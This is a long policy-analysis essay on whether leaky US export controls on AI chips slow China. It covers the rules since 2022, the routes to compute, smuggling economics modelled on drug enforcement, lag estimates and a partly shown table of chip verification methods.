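# Can partly enforced export controls slow AI development? Cost, delay and layered controls

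## What the controls restrict and how China obtains computing power

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines and parts used to make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency responsible for controls on civilian goods with military uses, writes and enforces the rules. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the first rule by saying that China was using such chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. A few weeks earlier, the White House national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim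 of keeping "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Chinese companies have got around the controls by buying restricted chips from smugglers, renting them in other countries and ordering them from foreign factories through intermediaries. Chinese factories also make some chips themselves. Critics conclude that the policy is futile, or that it speeds up substitution, the replacement of foreign chips with domestic ones. Defenders answer that controls can work despite these gaps if they make computing power (compute) more expensive, slower or riskier to get. Hardly anyone denies the gaps, so the dispute is about how much less compute China has than it would have had without the controls, and for how long.

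### What goes into an AI chip

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor works through them a few at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and leading developers link thousands of such chips in a data centre for a single training run. They need additional chips to run the finished model for users.

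AI computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing power equal to the rated 8-bit processing speed of one H100. The chip cost about $34,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, but it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 flagship. A buyer who can get only old chips therefore pays far more for the same amount of computation, even if each chip is cheap.

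A finished AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A step called advanced packaging joins them on one base. Memory speed matters because the arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly. According to CSIS, conventional memory transfers about 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM transfers 3,350. Most leading AI chips cannot be built without HBM.

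Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on the die. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), while older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which prints coarser lines. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with DUV by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one over another. This technique, called multi-patterning, adds steps to making every chip.

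| Input | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Manufacture of the logic die | TSMC | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

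The AI chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that TSMC alone has about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and no supplier in the table is Chinese. The US government can therefore reach most of the supply chain by regulating about a dozen companies, but several of them are under the jurisdiction of other governments, whose cooperation it needs.

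### The legal tools

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on a performance threshold. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can do about 990 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of an H100's TPP. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest tier if its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is 5.92 or more, as Export Compliance Daily reported when BIS set the figures in 2023. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers.

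A chip that crosses a threshold can still be exported if BIS grants the exporter a licence, which depends on the agency's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS expects to refuse, while under "case-by-case" review it may agree. BIS can therefore open or close the trade in a particular chip by changing the review policy and leaving the threshold as it is.

Other controls apply to particular buyers. Sellers need a licence to supply specified goods to companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List, which has included Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, since 2019. The list can miss companies linked to those on it. CSIS describes chipmakers linked to Huawei, including SwaySure, that operated with few or no restrictions because they passed as independent. BIS listed SwaySure only in December 2024, in a batch of about 140 companies.

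These controls apply to a factory in Taiwan only through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made outside the United States if their makers used American technology, software or tools, as nearly all advanced chipmakers do. BIS explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that each version of the rule covers only specific combinations of item, destination, buyer and use.

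Sellers are responsible for much of the policing. Several of the controls apply only when a seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, which under these rules includes awareness that one is highly probable. BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that should make a seller stop and ask questions. A seller who asks carefully will sometimes lose the sale, which is one reason to expect leaks.

### The rules since 2019

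China's lack of EUV machines goes back to 2019, when the Netherlands, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC never received the machine.

BIS issued its first broad rule on October 7, 2022. It required sellers to get a licence to send China any chip that both reached a TPP of 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also restricted tools for Chinese factories making advanced processors and memory. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip links kept them just outside the rule.

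A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test, which had proved easy to design around, with the density test. The same rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices or data centres are. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries covered before the latest changes at about 40.

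On December 2, 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking tools. Memory suppliers had until December 31 to comply, and Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips, set allocations for many countries, and controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies were to comply from May 15, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance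 Guidance*). It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026.

Meanwhile, policy on individual chips tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to fit under the 2023 thresholds, and sales stopped. In July the administration promised to grant licences. On January 15, 2026, BIS moved the much faster H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

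The latest rule, by contrast, tightens the controls. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the phrase as a sign that government officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

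### Five routes to compute

A Chinese company that wants compute has five ways to get it, called routes here, and the rules bear on them very unevenly.

Licensed purchase is China's simplest route to computing power. The thresholds of 2022 and 2023 narrowed this route, and the rule of January 2026 widened it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, qualifies easily. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the customer must screen its own remote users, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Because this cap rises with American sales,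 it limits China's share of a product more than the absolute quantity. Oddly, an exporter may get case-by-case review for H200s bound for Shanghai, while exports to the same customer's branch in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

Smuggling usually works by diversion, in which a controlled item goes to a buyer or country other than the authorised one. A company in a third country orders the chips, often already installed in servers, and sends them on. CSIS cites investigations that found single bulk orders worth more than $100 million. The main response was the 2023 country extension, which required licences for shipments to likely transit countries. BIS added further red flags in December 2024. The November 2026 rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries covered. Buyers in these countries with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier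 sends BIS monthly reports.

Through offshore rental, Chinese companies can use chips in data centres outside China without smuggling. For years this looked legal. BIS had advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the export rules because they ship nothing to their customers, as WilmerHale points out. In 2023 the agency asked for public comments on whether to regulate the practice, then left it largely unregulated. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

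The rule of November 2026 limits the computing power that data centres can make available to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, makes available to these companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts that to 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The seller of the chips must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume that the seller knew. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two gaps remain. The limit does not apply to systems used only for recommending products or content. It also does not apply to data centres inside the United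 States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

It is also unclear how well the rule will stand up in court. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported to serve a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, which conflicts with earlier advice that companies relied on. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over the rental of computing power, but Congress has not passed it. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports everything in the new rule.

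Critics of the controls worry most about domestic production, because pressure on the other routes gives Chinese buyers a reason to invest in it. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC manufactures them. The denial of EUV in 2019 and the tool restrictions of 2022 were meant to hold Chinese factories at roughly the 14-nanometre generation (a lower number means more densely packed transistors). But in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which SMIC had made by DUV multi-patterning. The Netherlands agreed that year to restrict its best DUV machines too, and in December 2024 BIS restricted tools used in multi-patterning. Restrictions on particular factories are hard to apply even when the target is clear. CSIS describes a bridge between an advanced SMIC plant and an unrestricted one, with an overhead track that could carry silicon wafers between them.

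The remaining route is for a Chinese company to design a chip and have a foreign factory make it, using an intermediary to hide its involvement if it is on the Entity List. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one that TSMC had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS had anticipated this risk in its 2023 rule, which told factories to treat an order from a Chinese company as suspect if the product would combine more than 50 billion transistors with HBM. In January 2025 BIS issued the stricter *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approved or authorised status. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways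 to rebut that presumption. The restrictions also affect friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) observes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

To make an AI chip, Huawei has to add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the die, whether the die comes from TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. It was relying on Samsung for that memory when BIS restricted HBM sales in December 2024. The restriction therefore affects both domestic production and fabrication abroad, and a company that gets a design past TSMC's checks still has to get around the HBM control before it has a usable chip.

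## Economic theory: how a control that leaks can still slow a buyer

Few defenders of the chip controls claim that the US government can stop all smuggling. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that no such regime is fully leakproof and that the goal should be "making evasion costly, risky, and limited in scale". *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at a markup and without warranties, while training a large model takes a big, steady supply of matching hardware for weeks at a time. Lenders and business partners also back away when they see a legal risk.

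A black market shows that some buyers cannot get what they want legally, but one could exist whether the controls cut China's compute by 2% or 80%. FDD is therefore too quick to treat the black market itself as proof that the controls work. That argument depends on how much enforcement adds to the price of a chip and how much time a developer loses by having fewer chips, but its advocates seldom give either figure.

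### Enforcement as a tax on smugglers

Economists usually start from a model of crime as an ordinary choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the satisfaction a person gets from money, the offender compares

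p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

with the best legal alternative. Raising p or f lowers this sum, so fewer people offend. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters: a 1% chance of losing $10 million deters as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 million. A government could then save on investigators by threatening heavier penalties. This works less well on a middleman who lives beyond the reach of American courts. For such a person f is small whatever the law provides, and most of the deterrence has to come from the risk of losing the goods.

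Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman extended this reasoning from offenders to whole markets in *Risks and Prices* (1986), an article about illegal drugs. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates their argument that enforcement acts almost like a tax. If police seize a third of all drugs every year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and they pass the cost on to buyers. They also charge for the risk of prison, just as deep-sea divers earn more than builders because their work is more dangerous.

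The same reasoning gives a minimum price for a smuggled chip. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a smuggler pays $30,000 for a chip, has a 20% chance of losing it on the way, and faces an expected penalty of $3,000 (say, a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $300,000). Only 80% of the chips bring in any money, so the break-even price is

(30,000 + 3,000) / 0.8 = $41,250

This is a premium of 37.5%. Lost chips account for $7,500 of it and the penalty for $3,750. The premium is very sensitive to the loss rate. It falls to 7%, which a buyer would hardly notice, with a 5% chance of loss and a $500 expected penalty, and rises to 120% with a 50% chance of loss and the original penalty. Smugglers also pay for freight and shell companies and want a profit, so the break-even price is the minimum they would accept. When chips are scarce, buyers may bid well above it.

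Seizures matter more in the chip trade than in the drug trade because a chip is expensive before any smuggler touches it. Growing and refining cocaine accounts for about 1% of the street price, so a trafficker can cheaply replace a load lost near the source. Caulkins and Reuter attribute more than half of the 1990 price to compensation for the risks of prison (24%) and violence (33%). If chip seizures are rare, the premium on smuggled chips will probably be modest.

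A company with a fixed budget that pays 50% more per chip gets a third fewer chips. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On a fixed budget, they would get 37.5% less compute.

### From fewer chips to lost time

A shortage of chips can be converted into a delay, because the compute available to AI developers grows so fast. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and that a follower's grows at the same rate but is always k times smaller. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own growth has made up the factor k. If that takes L years, then G^L = k, and so

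L = ln k / ln G

With a tenfold shortage (k = 10), the lag is about 10 months if G = 18 and about 15 months if G = 6.

Which value of G is right depends on what is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On the software side, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Multiplying the software gain by growth in training compute gives G = 30, and multiplying it by growth in chip sales gives 15. G = 6 describes a world in which software improves and physical compute stands still. (Chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, but the growth in training compute already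 includes that gain.)

| Shortage (k) | Lag if G = 6 | Lag if G = 18 | Lag if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a 50% premium on a fixed budget) | 2.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 3.1 | 7.6 months | 4.7 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 15.4 months | 9.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 100 | 30.8 months | 19.1 months | 16.2 months |

The top row shows that a 50% premium delays a buyer by less than three months, which weakens any case for controls that rests on price. A delay of most of a year requires roughly a tenfold shortage, which smuggling premiums of this size cannot produce. Even making a tenfold shortage ten times worse only doubles the delay, as the bottom row shows.

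The value of k is uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1, and said the gap in actual computing power was larger. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared individual chips. They calculated that the controls created a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips, and that proposed policy changes would cut it to 3.54-fold. With G = 18, those gaps correspond to lags of 13 and 5 months. But a buyer can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, so the gap per chip overstates the shortage of computing power.

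The controls did not cause the whole shortage either, since American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Because the formula uses logarithms, the lag from each cause can be calculated separately and the two added together. Suppose China would have had half as much compute as the United States without controls and has a tenth as much with them. If G = 18, the total lag is 9.6 months, of which the controls account for 6.7 and the difference in spending for 2.9.

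### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that both sides share algorithmic progress and benefit from it equally. This could be wrong in either direction. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute itself produces algorithmic progress, for instance because researchers can run more experiments. A country short of chips would then improve its software more slowly too, and would fall further behind each year. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* adds that some advances help only at scale. It attributes a 10- to 50-fold gain in efficiency at large scale to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A follower may know about such an advance and still lack the compute to benefit from it fully.

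On the other hand, reproducing a result is easier than getting it first. A follower can read the leader's papers, copy its methods and train on its models' answers (distillation). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that would shorten the lag caused by a tenfold compute shortage to about five or six months. The estimate is well above the yearly rates of three- to fourfold that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects from earlier work. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post thought its estimate was too high as a measure of catch-up progress, but also thought threefold was too low.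 The true rate for followers is probably somewhere in this range. If copying is easy, the lags in the table are more likely to be too long than too short.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses and a follower that catches up both by diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader, and by its own research. Diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes, so a shortage of compute mainly delays the last part of the catch-up. In the version where research capacity grows with the square root of compute, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has half the leader's research capacity. Such a follower could get close to the leader quickly and still struggle to overtake it. This fits a remark by James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, who told The Cipher Brief that China would probably remain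 a "fast follower" if the United States kept its lead in compute.

The formula also measures the gap in time, which is not always the gap that matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, studied a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially and a follower whose spending stays flat, with both benefiting from better chips and algorithms. They proved that the performance gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. The share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes is such a measure, because it cannot exceed 100%. On many measures without a limit, like the length of task a model can complete, the gap persists or grows. (For reasonably well-behaved measures of this kind, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.)

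Compute controls therefore give a lasting advantage in some capabilities and only a delay in others. The leader may stay ahead in automating the longest research projects for as long as it has more compute. For the risk that a rival's model will help a novice make a biological weapon, most of the danger arrives when the model crosses a fixed threshold, and a follower will cross it sooner or later. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap on a measure with an upper limit can widen for years before it narrows, so the follower may take a long time to catch up.

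### Rich buyers and small buyers

The analysis so far assumes that the buyer has a fixed budget. More generally, the effect of a higher price depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. A fixed budget corresponds to an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is one half, a 50% premium cuts purchases by only 18% and raises total spending by 22%, and the extra money goes to smugglers. If the Chinese state pays the whole premium, purchases do not fall.

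*The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2004) concluded that when demand is inelastic (an elasticity below one), enforcing a ban is worthwhile only if the banned good does society net harm, not merely if it is worth less to society than to its buyer. American officials would say that a chip in a Chinese weapons laboratory easily meets this test, but that is harder to say of a chip used to recommend videos. The paper also found that a tax on legal sales can reduce consumption more than an optimally enforced ban. The administration's decision of December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for 25% of the revenue somewhat resembles such a tax. If Nvidia passed on the full charge, the price would rise by a third, close to the smuggling premium worked out above, and the US government would collect the money. But the buyer could then order thousands of matching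 chips with a warranty, so China could get much more compute than it would through smuggling at nearly the same price.

Caulkins and Reuter illustrate the difference with petrol. When oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, motorists could always fill up if they paid enough. During the 1973 embargo, some could not buy petrol at all. A subsidy solves the problem of high prices but does not relieve a shortage. FDD's point about small, irregular batches is therefore stronger than its point about markups, provided smugglers cannot deliver in bulk.

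That proviso may not hold. Risk can fall as a market grows, even though large orders are more conspicuous than small ones. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping" in the drug trade: if a market grows tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half. Prices also don't always rise when enforcement grows faster than the market. American cocaine cost only a quarter as much in 2005 as in 1985, although a seller's risk of prison had plausibly risen more than fivefold. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. Caulkins and Reuter infer that police are better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking one that exists. If the same is true of chips, enforcement is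 most useful early, before smugglers have built up their suppliers and routes.

How much a control slows a buyer also depends on how many chips the buyer needs. At the premium in the example, 100 smuggled chips cost an extra $1.1 million, a trivial sum for a defence ministry. For 100,000 chips the extra cost is $1.1 billion, and the buyer has to find that many for sale. Many military uses, such as running a finished model that recognises targets in images, need few chips. A single training run also needs few compared with a whole industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make many products cheaply or experiment with new ones. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. A better test is how many models Chinese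 companies can develop, how many users they can serve and how much research they can run at once.

BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly by pointing to Chinese weapons and military planning, but the argument that controls work by raising costs is weakest for military buyers. The controls can still affect the military indirectly, because an army that adapts commercial models has to wait for companies to train them. This is the most plausible way the controls could slow military adaptation, as FDD claims they do. The armed forces would then face the same delay as the companies, and the price of their own chips would add little to it.

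### What a delay is worth

On both Rasser's view and that of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), delay is worth little unless the time is used. "The question is what we do with that time," Rasser said, and he suggested extending the technological lead and building stronger supply chains with allies. The paper argues that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads at all, so societies should use the interval to prepare defences.

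Alternatively, the lead may compound. If AI systems take over more of AI research, the country with more compute may also improve its algorithms faster, and k will grow. If the leader's advantage in effective compute grows by 50% a year, a threefold shortage becomes a tenfold one in about three years. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that temporary leads turn into permanent ones. It notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment, without gaining a durable lead in capability. This is a fair objection to predictions of runaway dominance but a poor one to the controls, because a tenfold advantage should produce a lag of only eight to ten months at recent growth rates.

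### Why denial may speed up substitution

The most serious theoretical objection is that the premium which slows Chinese AI developers also protects Chinese chipmakers. Suppose a Chinese factory could make an equivalent chip for $36,000, excluding the cost of building the factory. While imports cost $30,000, investors have no commercial reason to build it. Once smuggled chips cost $41,250, the factory can recover up to $5,250 of its construction cost on each chip it sells, or $5.25 billion on a million chips.

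Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, argued that an arms embargo raises the effective price of imports, which increases the incentive to produce at home. They compared free trade, uncoordinated controls and a cartel of exporting countries, and found that the possibility of domestic production significantly changed how each arrangement worked. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, added that a country building an arms industry makes an irreversible investment under uncertainty. Expectations therefore matter as much as current prices. Investors have reason to build if they expect an embargo to be permanent, but to wait if they expect it to end soon, because a factory built to replace imports may be useless once they return. The effect is less clear when policy keeps changing, as it did for the H20, because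 Chinese buyers cannot count on imports and Chinese chipmakers cannot count on being protected from them.

FDD replies first that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, well before the controls, so the drive for self-sufficiency did not depend on them. The controls could still have changed its pace. FDD's second reply is stronger. The United States also restricts chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, which makes domestic production more expensive. In the example, if a lack of good tools raises the factory's cost from $36,000 to $45,000 per chip, it loses money even against smuggled imports. A ban on chips alone encourages substitution, but a ban on both chips and tools may discourage it if the cost of making chips at home rises more than the price of imports. A government that wants independence whatever the cost may still cover the factory's losses.

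In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) built one of the few formal models that weigh both sides of this argument. In their model, companies do more research when they can sell to a larger market, and countries learn from the goods they import. Using patent citations from 1996 to 2019, they estimated that a 10% fall in trade reduces the flow of knowledge by roughly 3% to 5%. They then simulated a rise in the cost of exporting American dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to China. Chinese companies in those sectors do more research, as critics of controls predict, but not enough to make up for the lost learning, so China's technology in those sectors declines overall. American companies lose customers and do less research. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

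The result supports the critics on research spending and the defenders on the net effect, at a small cost to the United States. It should not settle the matter for AI chips, because the model represents controls as a higher cost of exporting and includes neither smuggling nor a single machine, like ASML's EUV tool, that a whole industry depends on. Results also depend heavily on the US government's goals. When Ma and colleagues looked for the tariffs that would most raise American income, they found it best to subsidise exports to China in sectors including information technology. They found prohibitive export taxes best only when they added the aim of making China poorer, which reduced the American gain from 3.95% of real income to 1.43%.

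Critics may also be right about the long run, which such estimates don't cover well. *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, accepts that semiconductor controls have a real effect in the short term but argues that most technology denial eventually creates rival systems of innovation that erode the advantage of the country imposing it. In the lag formula, k starts high and falls as Chinese factories expand, perhaps to a lower level than it would have reached without controls. Whether a stronger position now is worth a weaker one in the 2030s depends on when the lead matters most. The trade makes sense for someone who expects decisive advances in AI within a few years, but not for someone who expects a long, gradual competition.

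Rasser concedes that a technologically independent China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise, but he thinks keeping China dependent indefinitely is unrealistic. On that view, the controls at most hastened an independence that was coming anyway. The critics' case is strongest if Chinese companies would have continued to prefer the best American chips, against their government's wishes, had they been free to buy them.

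## When several imperfect controls work better than one

The smuggler in the earlier pricing example faced a single risk of losing the chips. In practice a smuggler may have to deceive the seller, the shipping company, customs officers and an inspector who visits the data centre months later. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for this use of several barriers, any one of which may fail.

The term "defense in depth" comes from military planning, and nuclear engineers took it up in the 1950s and 1960s. In a typical water-cooled reactor, ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes surround the pellets, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Designers assume any barrier could fail, so they rely on the others to hold.

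James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the idea its most familiar image in work that began around 1990. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are their weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as a manager's decision years earlier to cut maintenance staff, and these can widen the holes in several slices at once. The Fukushima nuclear plant had plenty of backups, but a single flood could disable nearly all of them. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the emergency diesel generators.

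Reason's model describes accidents, where the holes in the layers line up by chance. Smugglers look for a way through, and once they find one they can use it again. Layers should therefore work less well against smugglers than against accidents.

### When checks multiply and when they don't

Suppose a shipment of chips has to pass three checks, each of which catches 30% of illegal shipments. If the checks are independent, about 34% of illegal shipments get through (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With the figures used earlier (a $30,000 chip and a $3,000 expected penalty), a smuggler breaks even at a price of about $47,000 per chip with one check and about $96,000 with three.

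Now suppose all three officials rely on the same forged document. Any forgery that fools one official will fool the other two, so 70% gets through and the second and third checks add nothing.

Most real cases probably lie in between, because smugglers differ in skill. Suppose half the shipments come from amateurs, whom each check catches 60% of the time, and half come from professionals, who are never caught. Each check still catches 30% on average, but 53% of shipments now get past all three, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring that below 50%. If the professionals can supply the whole market, the price premium almost disappears, because they lose no chips, pay no fines and can sell for little more than the $30,000 they paid.

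The effects of checks also multiply only when a buyer has to get past all of them. The five routes to compute are alternatives, and a buyer will take the cheapest. If a smuggled chip costs $96,000 and a Chinese company can rent the same computing power in Malaysia for the equivalent of $35,000, a fourth check on smuggling achieves nothing. An unguarded route does more damage the further it can expand. Suppose that smuggling could supply 200,000 chips' worth of compute a year, offshore rental 500,000 and domestic production 300,000. Halving the smuggling would reduce Chinese buyers' total by a tenth if the other routes were already at full capacity, but would not reduce it at all if data centres abroad could rent out another 100,000 chips' worth.

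The more shipments a smuggler makes, the more likely the enforcer is to detect at least one. If each shipment has a 5% risk of detection, the chance of at least one detection over 20 shipments is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A developer who wants 100,000 chips and receives them 5,000 at a time needs that many shipments. The developer can still expect to get most of the chips. If the first detection shuts the smuggling ring down for good, the ring will have delivered about 12 of the 20 shipments on average, or 61% of the chips. If a new shell company takes over after every seizure, 95% of the chips arrive on average. The 64% figure assumes that each shipment carries an independent risk of detection, so it is too high if the same trick works every time.

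These calculations imply most of what a layered system needs. The checks must rely on different kinds of evidence, and every route that can expand must have some checks. Allied governments have to take part, or buyers will go to another country's suppliers. Because buyers keep searching for gaps, regulators must close them quickly. The system also needs people to detect smuggling, and smugglers must lose something when they are caught.

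### Ten ways to check on a chip

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten checks that the US government or private companies could introduce within about a year. It rates how reliably each check would expose three kinds of adversary: state-backed buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and professional brokers.

| Method | What the checker does | Rating | One way to defeat it |
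|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs | Low | Forge the papers |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers | High | Install dummy servers |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Substitute AI-generated video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff where to point a camera, live | Medium | Fake the video in real time |
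| Random return request | Orders the owner to send in particular chips within a day or two | High | Put the serial number on another chip |
| Timing check | Measures how quickly the chip answers a server | High | Tamper with the network or the server |
| Enhanced customer check | Investigates who owns the buyer | Medium | Use owners missing from the databases |
| Audit of customer checks | Confirms that the seller investigated its buyers | Medium | Fail to report a large buyer |
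| End-use cross-check | Compares the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Acquire a company with a plausible business |
| Compute audit | Adds up what a cloud provider supplied to each customer | Medium | Split the work among providers |

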